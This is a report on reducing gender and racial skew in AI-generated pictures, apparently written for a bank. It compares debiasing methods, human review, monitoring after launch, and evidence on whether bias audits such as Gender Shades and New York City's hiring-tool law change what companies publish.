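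Fine-tuning can also reduce skew if the training rewards variety. No single picture can be balanced, so the training has to score pictures in groups. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) reward a group of pictures for including a good example of each category.

In the simplest case, each picture belongs to one category, and the expected score for a group of k pictures is the sum over all categories of:

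1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Here q is the share of the model's pictures in that category. If 80% of the managers pictured are men and 20% are women, a pair of pictures scores 0.96 + 0.36, or 1.32. With equal shares, it scores 0.75 + 0.75, or 1.5, the maximum. Scoring pictures one at a time would always give 1, so training on that score would not favor one mix over another.

The model makes 16 pictures for a prompt such as "a photo of the face of a person", and CLIP scores each picture on every category. A picture gets credit in a category when it scores higher than every other picture it is compared with, so a clear example of a rare group gets more credit than another example of a common one. The training then makes the credited pictures more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. It changes a small add-on, not the main network. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the training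 took 19 to 23 hours of computing time on high-end chips, and it doesn't slow down the finished model.

Onoda and colleagues tested the result on 200 occupations that weren't in the training prompts. FairFace classified 27% of the people pictured as White, down from 57%, and 8% as Black, up from 3% but still far below an equal share of 20%. Picture quality held up. But much of the balance appeared only when pictures of different jobs were pooled. Only 19% of prompts produced all five racial groups in 16 pictures, up from 9%, whereas a generator with equal shares would do so for 86%.

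The gains also depended on how the prompt was worded. The researchers used a fairness score that runs from 0, when everyone belongs to one group, to 1, when all groups have equal shares. The score rose from 0.49 to 0.77 on prompts worded like those in training, but only from 0.33 to 0.45 on prompts that read "a professional headshot of a" followed by the job.

Training can fail if it uses the wrong kind of prompt. FLUX.1-dev drew 91% women for a sample of the general "person" prompts but 65% men for the test occupations, so training on the "person" prompts pushed the model towards drawing more men. The share of men for the test occupations stayed at 65%, and it rose to 71% with a rival training method. Training on other occupations worked better, improving the score to the equivalent of a 60/40 split. The bank would need to train on prompts like those its recruiters write.

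The method can only rebalance the kinds of people the model already sometimes draws, and the researchers tested it only with equal shares as the target. Equal shares suit the bank's standard for managers, but a company with a different reference mix should check that a method can target it. *Debias Anything* (2026) includes this in its comparison of debiasing methods, along with whether they need labels or retraining.

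### Editing the text representation

Before an image model generates a picture, a text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. Changing those numbers can change the person in the picture without retraining the model or rewording the prompt.

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, first compare the numbers for a prompt such as "a doctor" with those for the same prompt plus "female". They average the difference over ten occupations to get a general direction for "female". For each new picture, software picks a direction at random from the desired mix and adds it to the prompt's numbers:

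new numbers = original numbers + strength × direction

They tested this on four occupations that they hadn't used to calculate the directions, with 100 pictures of each. For mechanics generated by FLUX.1-dev, directions that combined race and gender moved the gender split from about 99/1 to about 56/44. Racial variety also rose sharply. The same setting worked less well for nurses, moving the split from 100/0 to about 82/18.

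One steering strength may not suit every occupation. Pictures of a carpenter switched from a man to a woman at a strength of about 0.75, but pictures of a nurse needed about 1.5 to switch to a man. Above 3, the pictures no longer looked much like the occupation. The bank would have to set the strength using its own prompts and check that pictures of managers are still recognizable as managers.

Other methods adjust the numbers repeatedly as the picture forms. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026) do this using feedback from CLIP in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, but their sample pictures come from Stable Diffusion 2.1. A newer model processes text differently, so the bank shouldn't assume such results will carry over.

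### Steering the model while the picture forms

The third approach changes the model's internal activity during drawing. An image model starts with random noise and turns it into a picture over a series of steps, passing the data through many layers of calculation at each step. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, looked for the layers that matter most for gender and race, and intervened only there. Their method, FairFlow, works as follows:

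1. Run two prompts that differ only in gender or race, starting from the same noise. Copy one layer's activity from the second run into the first, and see how close the first picture comes to the second. Repeat for each layer. The researchers chose four layers in FLUX.1-dev and six in Stable Diffusion 3.
2. For each chosen layer, learn a set of numbers that moves the activity in the first run towards that in the second. A penalty keeps these numbers small, so that they don't also change the background or lighting.
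3. When making a new picture, add those numbers at the chosen layers during roughly the first third of the drawing process, when the main features of the person form. Then rescale the activity to its original size.
4. Control the overall mix by choosing how often to apply each direction.

The researchers learned the directions from 30 occupations and tested them on 100 others, with six pictures per prompt. They measured fairness with the same formula as Onoda and colleagues and used software to score picture quality.

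| Attribute and model | Fairness, before → after | Picture quality, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, FLUX.1-dev | 0.084 → 0.600 | 0.735 → 0.725 |
| Race, FLUX.1-dev | 0.164 → 0.489 | 0.735 → 0.728 |
| Gender and race together, FLUX.1-dev | 0.135 → 0.556 | 0.735 → 0.710 |
| Gender, Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.113 → 0.597 | 0.749 → 0.739 |
| Race, Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.176 → 0.656 | 0.749 → 0.736 |
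| Gender and race together, Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.156 → 0.494 | 0.749 → 0.670 |

Correcting a single attribute lowered quality by less than 2%, and the pictures matched their prompts almost as well as before. Correcting gender and race together on Stable Diffusion 3 lowered the quality score by about 11%. Stronger steering lowered quality further, to 0.551, and reduced fairness from 0.494 to 0.336. The bank therefore can't assume that a stronger correction will bring it closer to its target.

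FairFlow added only 0.056 seconds per picture on Stable Diffusion 3. Choosing layers at random also improved the gender score on that model, to 0.430, so finding the right layers accounts for only part of the gain.

These scores are hard to convert into a share of women. If the gender score of 0.600 pools all the pictures, it means a 70/30 split, which would fail the bank's audit. If it averages separate scores for each prompt, the result is much better, because even a perfectly balanced generator would average only about 0.69 with six pictures per prompt. The formula fits either reading, so the bank should ask for the counts.

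### Pictures with several people

Many of the bank's pictures show a manager with a customer, but most of these methods were designed and tested on portraits of one person. A single correction to the whole picture pushes everyone in it the same way. One picture might show three Black women and the next three White men, so the totals across many pictures would look balanced even though the people within each picture would look oddly uniform.

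An October 2026 paper, *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, measured this effect on 4,500 pictures per method, each meant to show two to four people. Its score for variety within a picture runs from 0, when everyone belongs to the same group, to 1, when the people are as mixed as possible. Unmodified FLUX.1-dev scored 0.524. Embedding Arithmetic greatly reduced the overall racial skew but lowered the score to 0.285.

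The paper's own method steers each person in a picture separately. It lets the model draw normally for the first few steps, then uses the model's internal activity to find each person's outline. It assigns each person a gender and race at random, calculates a separate correction for each, and applies it only inside that person's outline. This raised variety within pictures to 0.794 on FLUX.1-dev, and from 0.549 to 0.832 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. In a study, 65 raters judged the new method's pictures more diverse than the unmodified model's in about nine out of ten comparisons.

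The overall gender balance improved much less. On FLUX.1-dev, the larger gender's share fell only from about 80% to 75%, which would still fail the bank's audit. The method also became less reliable as the number of people in a picture increased. In a separate check, people had the assigned gender 90% of the time in pictures of two people and 72% in pictures of four.

The method took 12.3 seconds to draw two people, instead of 7.8. For 50,000 such pictures a year, that adds about 63 hours of computing time, which would probably be manageable for a bank. More seriously, the method ignores what the prompt specifies. It would still vary the doctors' gender if the prompt asked for "four male doctors". The researchers suggest adding software to detect such requests. The bank would also need a way to identify the manager's outline, so that it could assign managers' genders from its template's shuffled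 list instead of at random.

### Gaps in the evidence

In their April 2026 survey, Smith and colleagues identify three weaknesses in research on mitigations. The code for some important methods is unavailable, researchers have no standard benchmark, and the metrics they choose can hide damage elsewhere.

Some newer work is more open. The code for the multi-person method has been released, as has the code from Onoda and colleagues. Chen and colleagues promise to release the code for FairFlow once their paper is accepted. Without that code, the bank would have to rebuild the method from the paper's description, and a failure could be due to the bank's own mistakes.

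Published scores are hard to compare because there is no common benchmark. Unmodified FLUX.1-dev has a gender score of 0.084 in the FairFlow tests but about 0.7 in tests by Onoda and colleagues, although both use the same formula and similar prompts. The occupations and labelling software differ, and Onoda and colleagues pool all their prompts, which can hide skew in individual jobs. It would therefore be meaningless to rank methods by scores from different papers.

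Results for rival methods also depend on who tests them. Chen and colleagues found that Weak Guidance had no effect on racial balance in Stable Diffusion 3. Onoda and colleagues tried several settings of the same method on the closely related 3.5 Medium and reported the best one, which raised the score from 0.49 to 0.74.

Researchers check for some side effects. Onoda and colleagues found that their training didn't add people to pictures of objects and landscapes, and FairFlow hardly changed the quality of unrelated pictures when it corrected one attribute. But the main results cover gender and race, so they can't show whether the added women all look 25 or smile more than the men.

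### Tests before relying on a published method

Smith and colleagues recommend measuring bias against a stated target together with picture quality, how well pictures follow the prompt, performance on new subjects, and side effects. To do this, the bank would compare the unmodified model, the brand version, and the brand version with the mitigation, using the same prompts and settings. It should apply the mitigation after the brand fine-tuning and recalculate any steering directions, because later training may weaken an earlier correction.

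The bank should then check the following:

- Does the method reach the bank's reference mix for each job, in prompts that recruiters write?
- Does it leave stated attributes, real people and historical scenes alone? If not, the bank needs a reliable way to switch it off for those requests.
- In pictures of two or more people, who is the manager and who is the customer?
- Do age, pose, clothing or picture quality change for one group more than another? Do the safety filters still work?
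- Does a labeller that played no part in the training find the same improvement? In one test by Onoda and colleagues, changing a training setting raised CLIP's fairness score from 0.66 to 0.70, while FairFace's slipped from 0.77 to 0.76. CLIP had supplied the training reward.

The bank should also test its prompt template on the same model, and test FairPro if the model uses a system prompt. Retraining or steering is worth the work only if it fixes a problem that these simpler methods don't, such as the model drawing men when the prompt asks for a woman.

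## Human review before publication and monitoring after launch

An audit measures what an image system produces, but the public sees only the pictures that staff choose. Suppose the bank's system produces four pictures per request, each with a 25% chance of showing a woman, and recruiters publish one of them. Recruiters who choose a woman whenever they can will publish a picture of a woman for 68% of requests (1 − 0.75⁴). Those who choose a man whenever they can will publish a picture of a woman only when all four show women, which happens in 0.4% of requests (0.25⁴). An audit of the system would give the same result for both groups.

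These figures assume that the four pictures are independent. If they instead have the within-prompt correlation of 0.2 assumed for the audit, staff have less variety to choose from, and women would appear in roughly 57% and 3% of the pictures the two groups publish.

The bank therefore needs a separate count of its published pictures. It should also keep the pictures that recruiters turned down, which help show where a skew came from. Suppose recruiters make 1,000 requests for managers in a quarter, and 25% of the 4,000 pictures offered show women. If recruiters chose at random, about 250 of the 1,000 published pictures would show women, give or take 27 at most. If only 120 do, the recruiters' choices have added to the skew. They may have a good reason, such as badly drawn hands or worse lighting in the pictures of women, so the bank should ask them before assuming they chose out of habit.

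Selection can also reduce a skew. The bank could tell recruiters in advance whether each picture should show a woman or a man, and have them request another batch of four when none fits. With this system, they would need about 1.5 batches on average to get a woman. But a batch with at least one woman has only about 1.5 women on average, while a batch with at least one man has about three men. Recruiters would have fewer pictures of women to choose from, so the published pictures of women might look worse or more alike than those of men. Changing the prompt avoids this problem if the system follows the new prompt.

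### Faults that one picture can't reveal

A reviewer cannot detect demographic skew from a single picture. If women make up 50% of the managers drawn by one system and 5% of those drawn by another, a picture of a male manager could easily come from either. Ten men in a row would be much more informative, because the skewed system would produce them about 60% of the time and the balanced one about 0.1% of the time. But a reviewer who approves one picture a day is unlikely to remember the last ten, and even one who suspected a skew would have no reason to reject any particular picture of a man over another.

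Stereotypes can also come from the way pictures are combined. In 2025 a television advert for Sanex shower gel showed two black models with itchy or cracked skin, then a white model with smooth skin after a shower. Two viewers complained. Clearcast, which checks British television adverts before broadcast, argued that the advert was inclusive and simply showed a "before and after", but the Advertising Standards Authority upheld the complaint. It accepted that the message was unintended and "might appear coincidental or pass unnoticed by some viewers". A reviewer who approved each shot separately could have missed the problem, because the stereotype came from the order of the shots.

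Other faults are visible in a single picture, yet companies still publish such pictures. AP (2025) reported that Swatch withdrew a campaign worldwide over a picture of an Asian model pulling back the corners of his eyes, and some critics asked how the picture had passed internal review. The campaign is not known to have involved AI, but a bank that reviews generated pictures could make the same mistake.

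A second reviewer helps only if they catch faults the first one misses. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of faults will together miss 9% if their misses are independent, but still 30% if they miss the same faults.

### Evidence on whether people notice bias

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how ordinary users look for bias in generated pictures. They built a website that can show the results of two prompts side by side, keeps a history of each user's prompts, and offers examples from expert audits. After a ten-minute introduction, 45 students at a US university used it for 40 minutes to test Stable Diffusion 2.0 and filed 164 reports of possible harm.

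Comparing pictures seems to have helped students notice faults. One student saw nothing wrong with pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to pictures of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Others noticed faults only when they looked back through their history. In 74% of the reports, students compared pictures from different prompts. But they spent an average of 82.6% of their time on the comparison page, so this doesn't show that comparing finds more faults per minute than looking at pictures from one prompt.

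The examples may have helped too. Students who viewed more of them filed more reports per prompt, with a correlation of 0.77, though keen students may simply have done more of both. The examples also narrowed the search, as students who viewed many of them often submitted close variations. Race and gender made up 69% of the tags for affected groups. A bank that trains reviewers only with pictures of male executives should expect them to find more male executives and overlook other problems, such as how its adverts show older customers.

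Deng and colleagues then recruited 84 other people online to check the reports. On average, 80% agreed that they could understand why the reporter found the pictures harmful. This figure measures how clear the reports were, not how many identified a real bias. For a few reports, the whole research team understood the harm but most of the checkers didn't. The researchers suspect that some of these came from students whose groups had few members among the checkers. The bank shouldn't dismiss a report just because most reviewers disagree with it.

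The study can't show how often the bank's recruiters would notice bias in ordinary work. The students knew they were looking for harm, they all had the website's help, and nobody counted the faults they missed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, people chose stereotyped pictures more often when offered more of them, which gives some reason to doubt that recruiters would notice the bias.

The bank can test its reviewers by adding pictures with known faults to the normal queue and blocking those pictures from publication. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, their true detection rate could be from about 48% to 85%. This estimate is rough, but it would show whether reviewers catch most faults or hardly any.

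### A review procedure for the bank

The bank needs one review of each picture and another of the whole campaign. If recruiters publish one picture in four, about 12,500 of the year's 50,000 pictures need review. At one minute each, that takes about 208 hours. Reviewing them again in sheets of 50, at ten minutes a sheet, adds only about 42 hours.

| | Single picture | Whole campaign |
|---|---|---|
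| Reviewer | A colleague who didn't write the prompt or choose the picture | Someone outside the campaign team, with one reviewer in London and one in Dublin |
| Material | The picture beside the brief and the original prompt | Every picture in its final order, with captions and placement |
| Questions | Does it show what the brief asked for? Does it add a role, object, pose or look that ties the person to a stereotype? Does any lettering match the brief? | Who appears in each role? Do women and men in the same role differ in age, clothing or pose? What does the order suggest? |
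| Power | Can hold the picture | Can hold the campaign |

Asking reviewers to imagine the people in a picture swapping places is more useful than asking "Does this look biased?", which leaves them to guess what to look for. If the picture shows a man explaining a loan to a woman, the reviewer imagines the woman explaining it to the man and asks whether anything would then seem odd. If not, the picture passes, and the campaign reviewer counts how often men do the explaining across the campaign.

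A reviewer who holds back a picture should have to explain what is wrong with it. All 11 people in an early part of the WeAudit research had trouble explaining a problem, even when they sensed one. The researchers' report form asks what the person observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and how the pictures would look with the problem fixed. The bank can use the same questions, and the answer to the last one often gives the clearest instruction for a new prompt.

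People sometimes notice faults that relate to their own lives, so reviewers with varied backgrounds should catch more. But the bank shouldn't make its few Black employees responsible for checking every picture of a Black customer. It can invite comments from anyone and pay for outside reviewers when a campaign concerns a group that its staff know little about.

Both reviewers need the power to delay publication, even on the day of a launch. Any manager who overrules them should give signed, written reasons. Only the owner named in the checklist can suspend the image system, so a reviewer must be able to contact the owner directly. Otherwise, a reviewer who sees the same fault every week can only keep rejecting pictures one at a time.

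### Monitoring after launch

Review before publication doesn't detect slow changes in the system or in staff habits. The bank can use four kinds of monitoring, each of which misses something that another can catch.

| Monitoring | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of test prompts | Changes in the system's output, including unannounced ones | Staff choices and subjects outside the set |
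| A count of published pictures | Skew from any source, including staff choices | The cause, and most rare faults |
| Complaints | Offensive pictures and sequences that viewers recognise | Skew across pictures that look harmless separately |
| Records of revised prompts | Stereotypes added in words before the system draws the picture | Whatever the image model adds itself, and refused requests |

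The bank should run the fixed set on a schedule and after every version change. The contract's notice clause covers announced changes, and the scheduled tests are meant to catch the rest. If the vendor changes something without announcing it, a bank that tests monthly will find the change after about two weeks on average, having published about 520 pictures. A bank that tests quarterly will have published about 1,560. If each test costs £2,000, monthly testing costs £24,000 a year and quarterly testing £8,000.

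Using the same prompts each time makes changes easier to detect. With 100 prompts, five pictures each and the correlation assumed earlier, two tests of an unchanged, balanced system would normally differ by less than 6 percentage points. With new prompts each time, they could differ by about 8. However, recruiters' requests will change over the year, so the bank should also test a small batch of recent prompts and report those results separately.

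The bank should sample published pictures from its website and live adverts, not from the image system's log, so that the sample includes pictures recruiters made on personal accounts. If the chance of selecting a picture is proportional to its number of views, the share of women in the sample estimates the share of views that go to pictures of women. The bank should count a picture each time it is drawn. A sample of 400 gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, but is much too small to rule out rare demeaning pictures (see the section on audits).

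Complaints provide information that counts cannot, but they arrive late and only from people who bother to complain. The complaint form should have fields for a screenshot, the date and where the person saw the picture.

If the vendor returns revised prompts, software can count words such as "he", "she", "young" and "silver-haired" each week. A sudden change in the counts is a reason to run the fixed set early. The bank should also record how often the revised-prompt field is empty, because otherwise the problem would seem to disappear if the vendor stopped returning the text.

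Monitoring is useful only if a bad result leads to action. For pictures of managers, with the wider limits considered for the audit, the bank's rule might read:

The owner investigates if the share of women in the fixed test moves more than 6 percentage points from its level at launch. Recruiters stop using the system for pictures of managers if the share falls below 40% or rises above 60%. The same limits apply to published pictures, weighted by views. If the published pictures fail but the fixed test passes, the owner reviews how staff choose and place pictures. If even one picture is confirmed to be demeaning, the bank withdraws it the same day and checks every other picture from the same prompt.

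An unchanged system would trigger an investigation by chance in about 3% of tests. A system whose share of women had dropped 10 points to exactly 40% would fall below the lower limit in only about half of tests, but the drop would nearly always trigger an investigation. The bank also needs a record of where it has published each picture so that it can find any it has to withdraw.

### Changes after approval

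In April 2026, a feature of the design platform Canva changed the lettering on a user's poster from "Cats for Palestine" to "Cats for Ukraine". The feature, Magic Layers, divides a flat picture into parts for editing. According to PetaPixel's *Canva’s New AI-Powered Tool Caught Swapping ‘Palestine’ for ‘Ukraine’* (2026), others reproduced the fault, but the word "Gaza" was unaffected. Canva apologised and fixed the fault. According to Gizmodo's *Canva Admits Its AI Tool Removed ‘Palestine’ From Designs*, the company called the problem isolated and said it would audit the cause and review its internal testing.

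The fault affected lettering rather than people, so a count of women and men would not have detected it. A fixed test could have, and software could have run it without any judgement about bias, because the feature isn't supposed to change the words. But the test would have worked only if it included the right word; a poster about Gaza would have passed. A bank that advertises in Ireland might include both "Derry" and "Londonderry" in such a test. The user who reported the error knew what the poster was supposed to say. A human reviewer could also have caught it by checking against the original poster, but only if the review came after the last edit.

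The second incident was harder to prevent. The games publisher Finji accused TikTok of using AI to alter its adverts without permission. One altered picture showed a game's heroine with "a bikini bottom, impossibly large hips and thighs", according to Engadget's *Tunic publisher claims TikTok ran 'racist, sexist' AI ads*. The character is a Black woman who looks nothing like this in the game, and Kotaku noted that the change plays into racist stereotypes. Finji had switched off TikTok's two AI options for adverts, and a TikTok agent confirmed this. TikTok first said it had found no sign of AI-generated material. It later stopped disputing Finji's account and pointed to an advert format that Finji had apparently joined without knowing. TikTok offered to request an opt-out but didn't guarantee approval, according to Outlook Respawn's *Finji Alleges TikTok Ran Racist GenAI Ads Without Consent*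 (2026).

Review before publication couldn't have caught the altered adverts, because Finji says it had no way to see or edit them. Testing its own image tools wouldn't have helped either, since the change happened on TikTok's side. A count of the files Finji had uploaded would have included only the originals. Complaints from followers did alert Finji, but only after people had seen the adverts.

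Advertisers have had similar trouble with Meta. In Marketing Brew's *Meta’s AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026), the head of one agency says that when staff copied approved adverts, AI features turned back on and generated new pictures. Meta replied that advertisers can opt out at any time and that it tests these features on a small share of an advert's viewings. Altered versions are therefore hard for an advertiser to find. If 2% of viewings show an altered picture, an employee who looks at the advert 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing one.

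Even obvious errors can stay online for days. PPC Land (2026) reported that Meta's software altered a supplied photograph in an advert for the outdoor retailer REI, and that REI said Meta had enrolled it in the tool automatically. The altered bicycle had handlebars at both ends, and the advert ran for a week before it came down on 22 June, according to TechSpot. A bank shouldn't expect viewers to be any faster to report a subtler change, such as a manager who now looks ten years younger.

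The bank should therefore check the platform's AI settings whenever it creates or copies an advert, ask for a copy of every version the platform shows, and include those versions in its count of published pictures. If a platform won't supply them or guarantee an opt-out, the bank can still advertise vacancies there using only text and its logo, so that there are no people for the software to alter.

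## Whether audits and governance programmes reduce biased output

A technical fix can work in a test without changing what a company publishes. FairPro reduced skew in open models, but its tests couldn't show whether a company would install it, keep it switched on and publish the results. Suppose a prompt template raises the share of women among the bank's generated managers from 20% to 50%, but staff use it for only 60% of requests. The overall share will be 38%, and recruiters could lower it further when they choose which pictures to publish.

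A governance programme should get staff to use a fix for biased output and notice when it stops working. There is little evidence that such programmes change what companies publish, and the best evidence comes from outside image generation.

### What researchers have measured inside companies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in companies and found that companies now do much more responsible-AI work. In the earlier studies, many participants had never tested a system for fairness, and those who had were often reacting to a public incident. Studies published since 2023 more often describe specialist roles, routine testing and wider use of fairness software. At some companies, good documentation counts towards employees' performance targets.

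However, the methods behind these findings are poorly suited to measuring effects. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with 27 participants on average. Surveys were used in 28 and workshops in 26, with some overlap, but only two studies ran controlled experiments. An employee can tell an interviewer that the company tests its system every month, but usually can't say what the system would have produced without the tests. Following people over time doesn't remove this limit. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and their impression that people had come to take AI ethics more seriously is evidence about attitudes rather than output.

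More than 100 of the studies reported that policies and tools were too general for the work people were doing. For instance, fairness software built for systems that classify people was little help in judging whether a chatbot's tone was appropriate. A bank using an image generator would probably have a similar problem, because software that compares loan approval rates can't be used to evaluate a picture of a cashier. Only 19 studies proposed something designed for a particular use, industry or stage of development. Most of the research is also about older predictive systems, and Deng and colleagues say it's unclear how much of it applies to generative AI.

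Practitioners in several studies said that lack of time and staff had turned documentation into a compliance task. Some people also ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then chose some to justify calling the model fair. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts procedures that satisfy a regulator but leave its practices and risks largely unchanged.

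For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 and surveyed 303 people in product-management roles across several industries. In the survey, 30.0% said they had tested generative AI for fairness or bias, 25.4% said they had audited a tool, and 19.8% said they had taken no responsible-AI action. About 77% said it wasn't clear what responsible use looks like. One manager said "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this" when describing the many teams involved before a launch.

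People were more likely to report bias tests and audits if their company had committed leaders, written policies or clear incentives. For example, the odds of auditing a tool were 2.2 times as high for people whose company had a policy on generative AI. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of people without a policy ran audits, about 35% of people with one would. The policy may not be the cause, since a company that already cares about bias is more likely both to write a policy and to run audits. The answers were also self-reported, and nobody examined the products.

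Research on the tools has the same gap. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) analysed 37 publications that discussed evaluations of 27 tools. Most of these evaluations tested whether people found the tool usable, typically in small laboratory studies. To call a tool effective, researchers would need to show that using it caused the desired result in a given setting. A checklist could be clear, quick and popular without changing the images a company generates. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025) also notes a lack of empirically proven methods.

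None of this research compares the pictures a company published before and after it set up a governance programme. The review of 161 studies covered only research with human participants, so it would have excluded a study that only counted pictures. A company may also have made the comparison privately, and would have little reason to publish a disappointing result.

### Error rates after a public audit

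The most direct evidence that an audit can change a product comes from face-analysis software. In the Gender Shades audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ identified gender in photographs. The products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The auditors sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018.

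*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, two companies the first audit hadn't covered.

| Company | Gap between best and worst group, May 2017 | Gap between best and worst group, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 points |
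| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 points |

All three companies named in the first audit, Gender Shades, had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The audit probably contributed, since the largest improvements came in the group where it had found the most errors, and both IBM and Microsoft mentioned it when they announced their updates. The researchers hadn't shared their test photographs, although they had published enough detail for a company to build a similar set.

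The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is limited because neither has a 2017 result to show whether it improved more slowly than the named companies. The named companies might also have improved somewhat without the audit.

The case also shows why someone other than the vendor should repeat the test. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the audit, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence. An image vendor could get a similarly flattering result by leaving out every picture its labeller found unclear.

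This evidence applies better to image vendors than to the bank. A vendor can retrain its model, but the bank can't retrain a model it buys. Outsiders can test a vendor's product through a developer interface and publish a comparison with its rivals, but they can't easily count the bank's pictures or find out how many people saw each one. The goal is also less clear for image generators than for face-analysis software, which can be right or wrong about a photograph. No single picture of a manager is correct, so a vendor could reject the audit's reference mix, and customers might disagree about the mix they want.

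An improvement on the audited task may not extend to others. A 2019 NIST study tested 189 algorithms, many of them on whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Similarly, an image vendor might balance the number of women and men in pictures of managers but still make the women look younger than the men.

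### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of certain automated hiring and promotion tools since July 2023. Employers that use one must obtain an independent audit each year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law doesn't cover image generators, but it shows what can happen when companies must publish audits without having to pass them.

The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

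For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The remaining employers may not have broken the law. It applies only if the tool carries enough weight in a decision, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers largely judge that weight for themselves, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said the law didn't apply to them.

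Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Such selection can make published audits very misleading. If 50 of 100 tools passed, and employers published 30 of the passing audits but only two of the failing ones, readers would see a pass rate of 94% when the true rate was 50%.

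In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published up to November 2024. Of this larger set, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. That figure isn't directly comparable with nine out of 386 because it counts whole audits, many of which contain several ratios.

The audits also had serious gaps. In 83% of them, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. If all these applicants had belonged to whichever group was being checked, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If they had resembled the other applicants, the figure would have been 28%. Some audits used invented data instead of data from real applicants, including scores from a random-number generator.

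Missing labels would cause the same problem in the bank's audit. If 150 of 300 clearly labelled managers are women, the share is 50%. But if another 100 have no clear label, the share among all 400 could be anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%.

Gerchick and colleagues had reports from both 2023 and 2024 in 13 cases, but couldn't tell from them whether the tools had improved. Some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. Many didn't identify the version of the tool, so a better ratio could have come from a new product, different applicants or a different set of jobs.

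Enforcement was also weak. New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had found one potential violation among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

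These counts measure whether employers followed the rules. They don't show whether hiring became more or less fair, or what a well-enforced law with a pass mark would achieve. The lesson for the bank is mostly about incentives. Any company that chooses the scope of its audit and then decides whether to publish it can make itself look better than it is.

### Why a newer model can improve without an audit

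A vendor's newer models may show less bias for reasons other than audits, even if researchers published an audit between the two releases. Earlier comparisons found such improvement only on some measures. The vendor could have changed its training data to get sharper pictures, or added a language model that happens to describe more women. It could also have been responding to customer complaints or to a competitor that did better.

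Sometimes a vendor responds to an audit by changing the output only for the prompts the audit used, so a repeat test should include prompts the vendor hasn't seen.

A comparison with a company that has no programme can separate some of these causes. Suppose women rise from 20% to 40% of the managers in the bank's pictures during the first year of its programme, and from 20% to 36% at a similar bank with the same vendor and no programme. The estimated effect of the programme is then only 4 of the 20 percentage points, and chance could account for that too.

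A simple before-and-after comparison also tends to favour the programme, because companies often act after a bad result or a complaint. Suppose the true share of women in the bank's generated pictures is 30% all year, and the bank labels a sample of 100 each quarter. By chance, the worst of the four quarters will typically show about 25%. If the bank starts a programme in response to that result, the next one will probably be closer to 30% even if the programme does nothing.

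### The case that audits work

Audits seem most likely to change a product when outsiders publish the results, name the companies and repeat the test, as Gender Shades did. The companies it audited sold competing products, so each had reason to worry about losing customers to whichever fixed the problem first. Researchers could do the same for image generators by sending each vendor its results, publishing the share of women in each vendor's images of each job a few weeks later, and testing again with new prompts the following year.

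A private audit lacks that publicity, but it can still have an effect if the bank has the power to block a launch. Even if no vendor changed anything, the audit could improve the bank's pictures by helping it choose a more balanced system. Suppose the four shortlisted systems draw women as 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of managers. If the bank ignored skew and was equally likely to buy any of them, it would get 35% on average. If it instead ran the 500-picture audit on each and bought the most balanced, it would nearly always get the 50% system.

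Rules can also influence companies before anyone enforces them. Deng and colleagues found that companies often create policies, roles and budgets for responsible AI because they expect regulation. Those resources make proper tests possible, and the product-manager survey found that bias tests and audits were more common where companies had such support. The resources can reduce biased output only if companies use some of them to measure the output and act on the results.

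### The case that audits mainly reassure

The company that benefits from a good result usually controls the audit. It can choose easy prompts, a favourable reference mix or a labeller that makes the result look better. It can also drop a test that went badly without anyone outside knowing. The New York law required independent auditors, but some clients still kept their results private.

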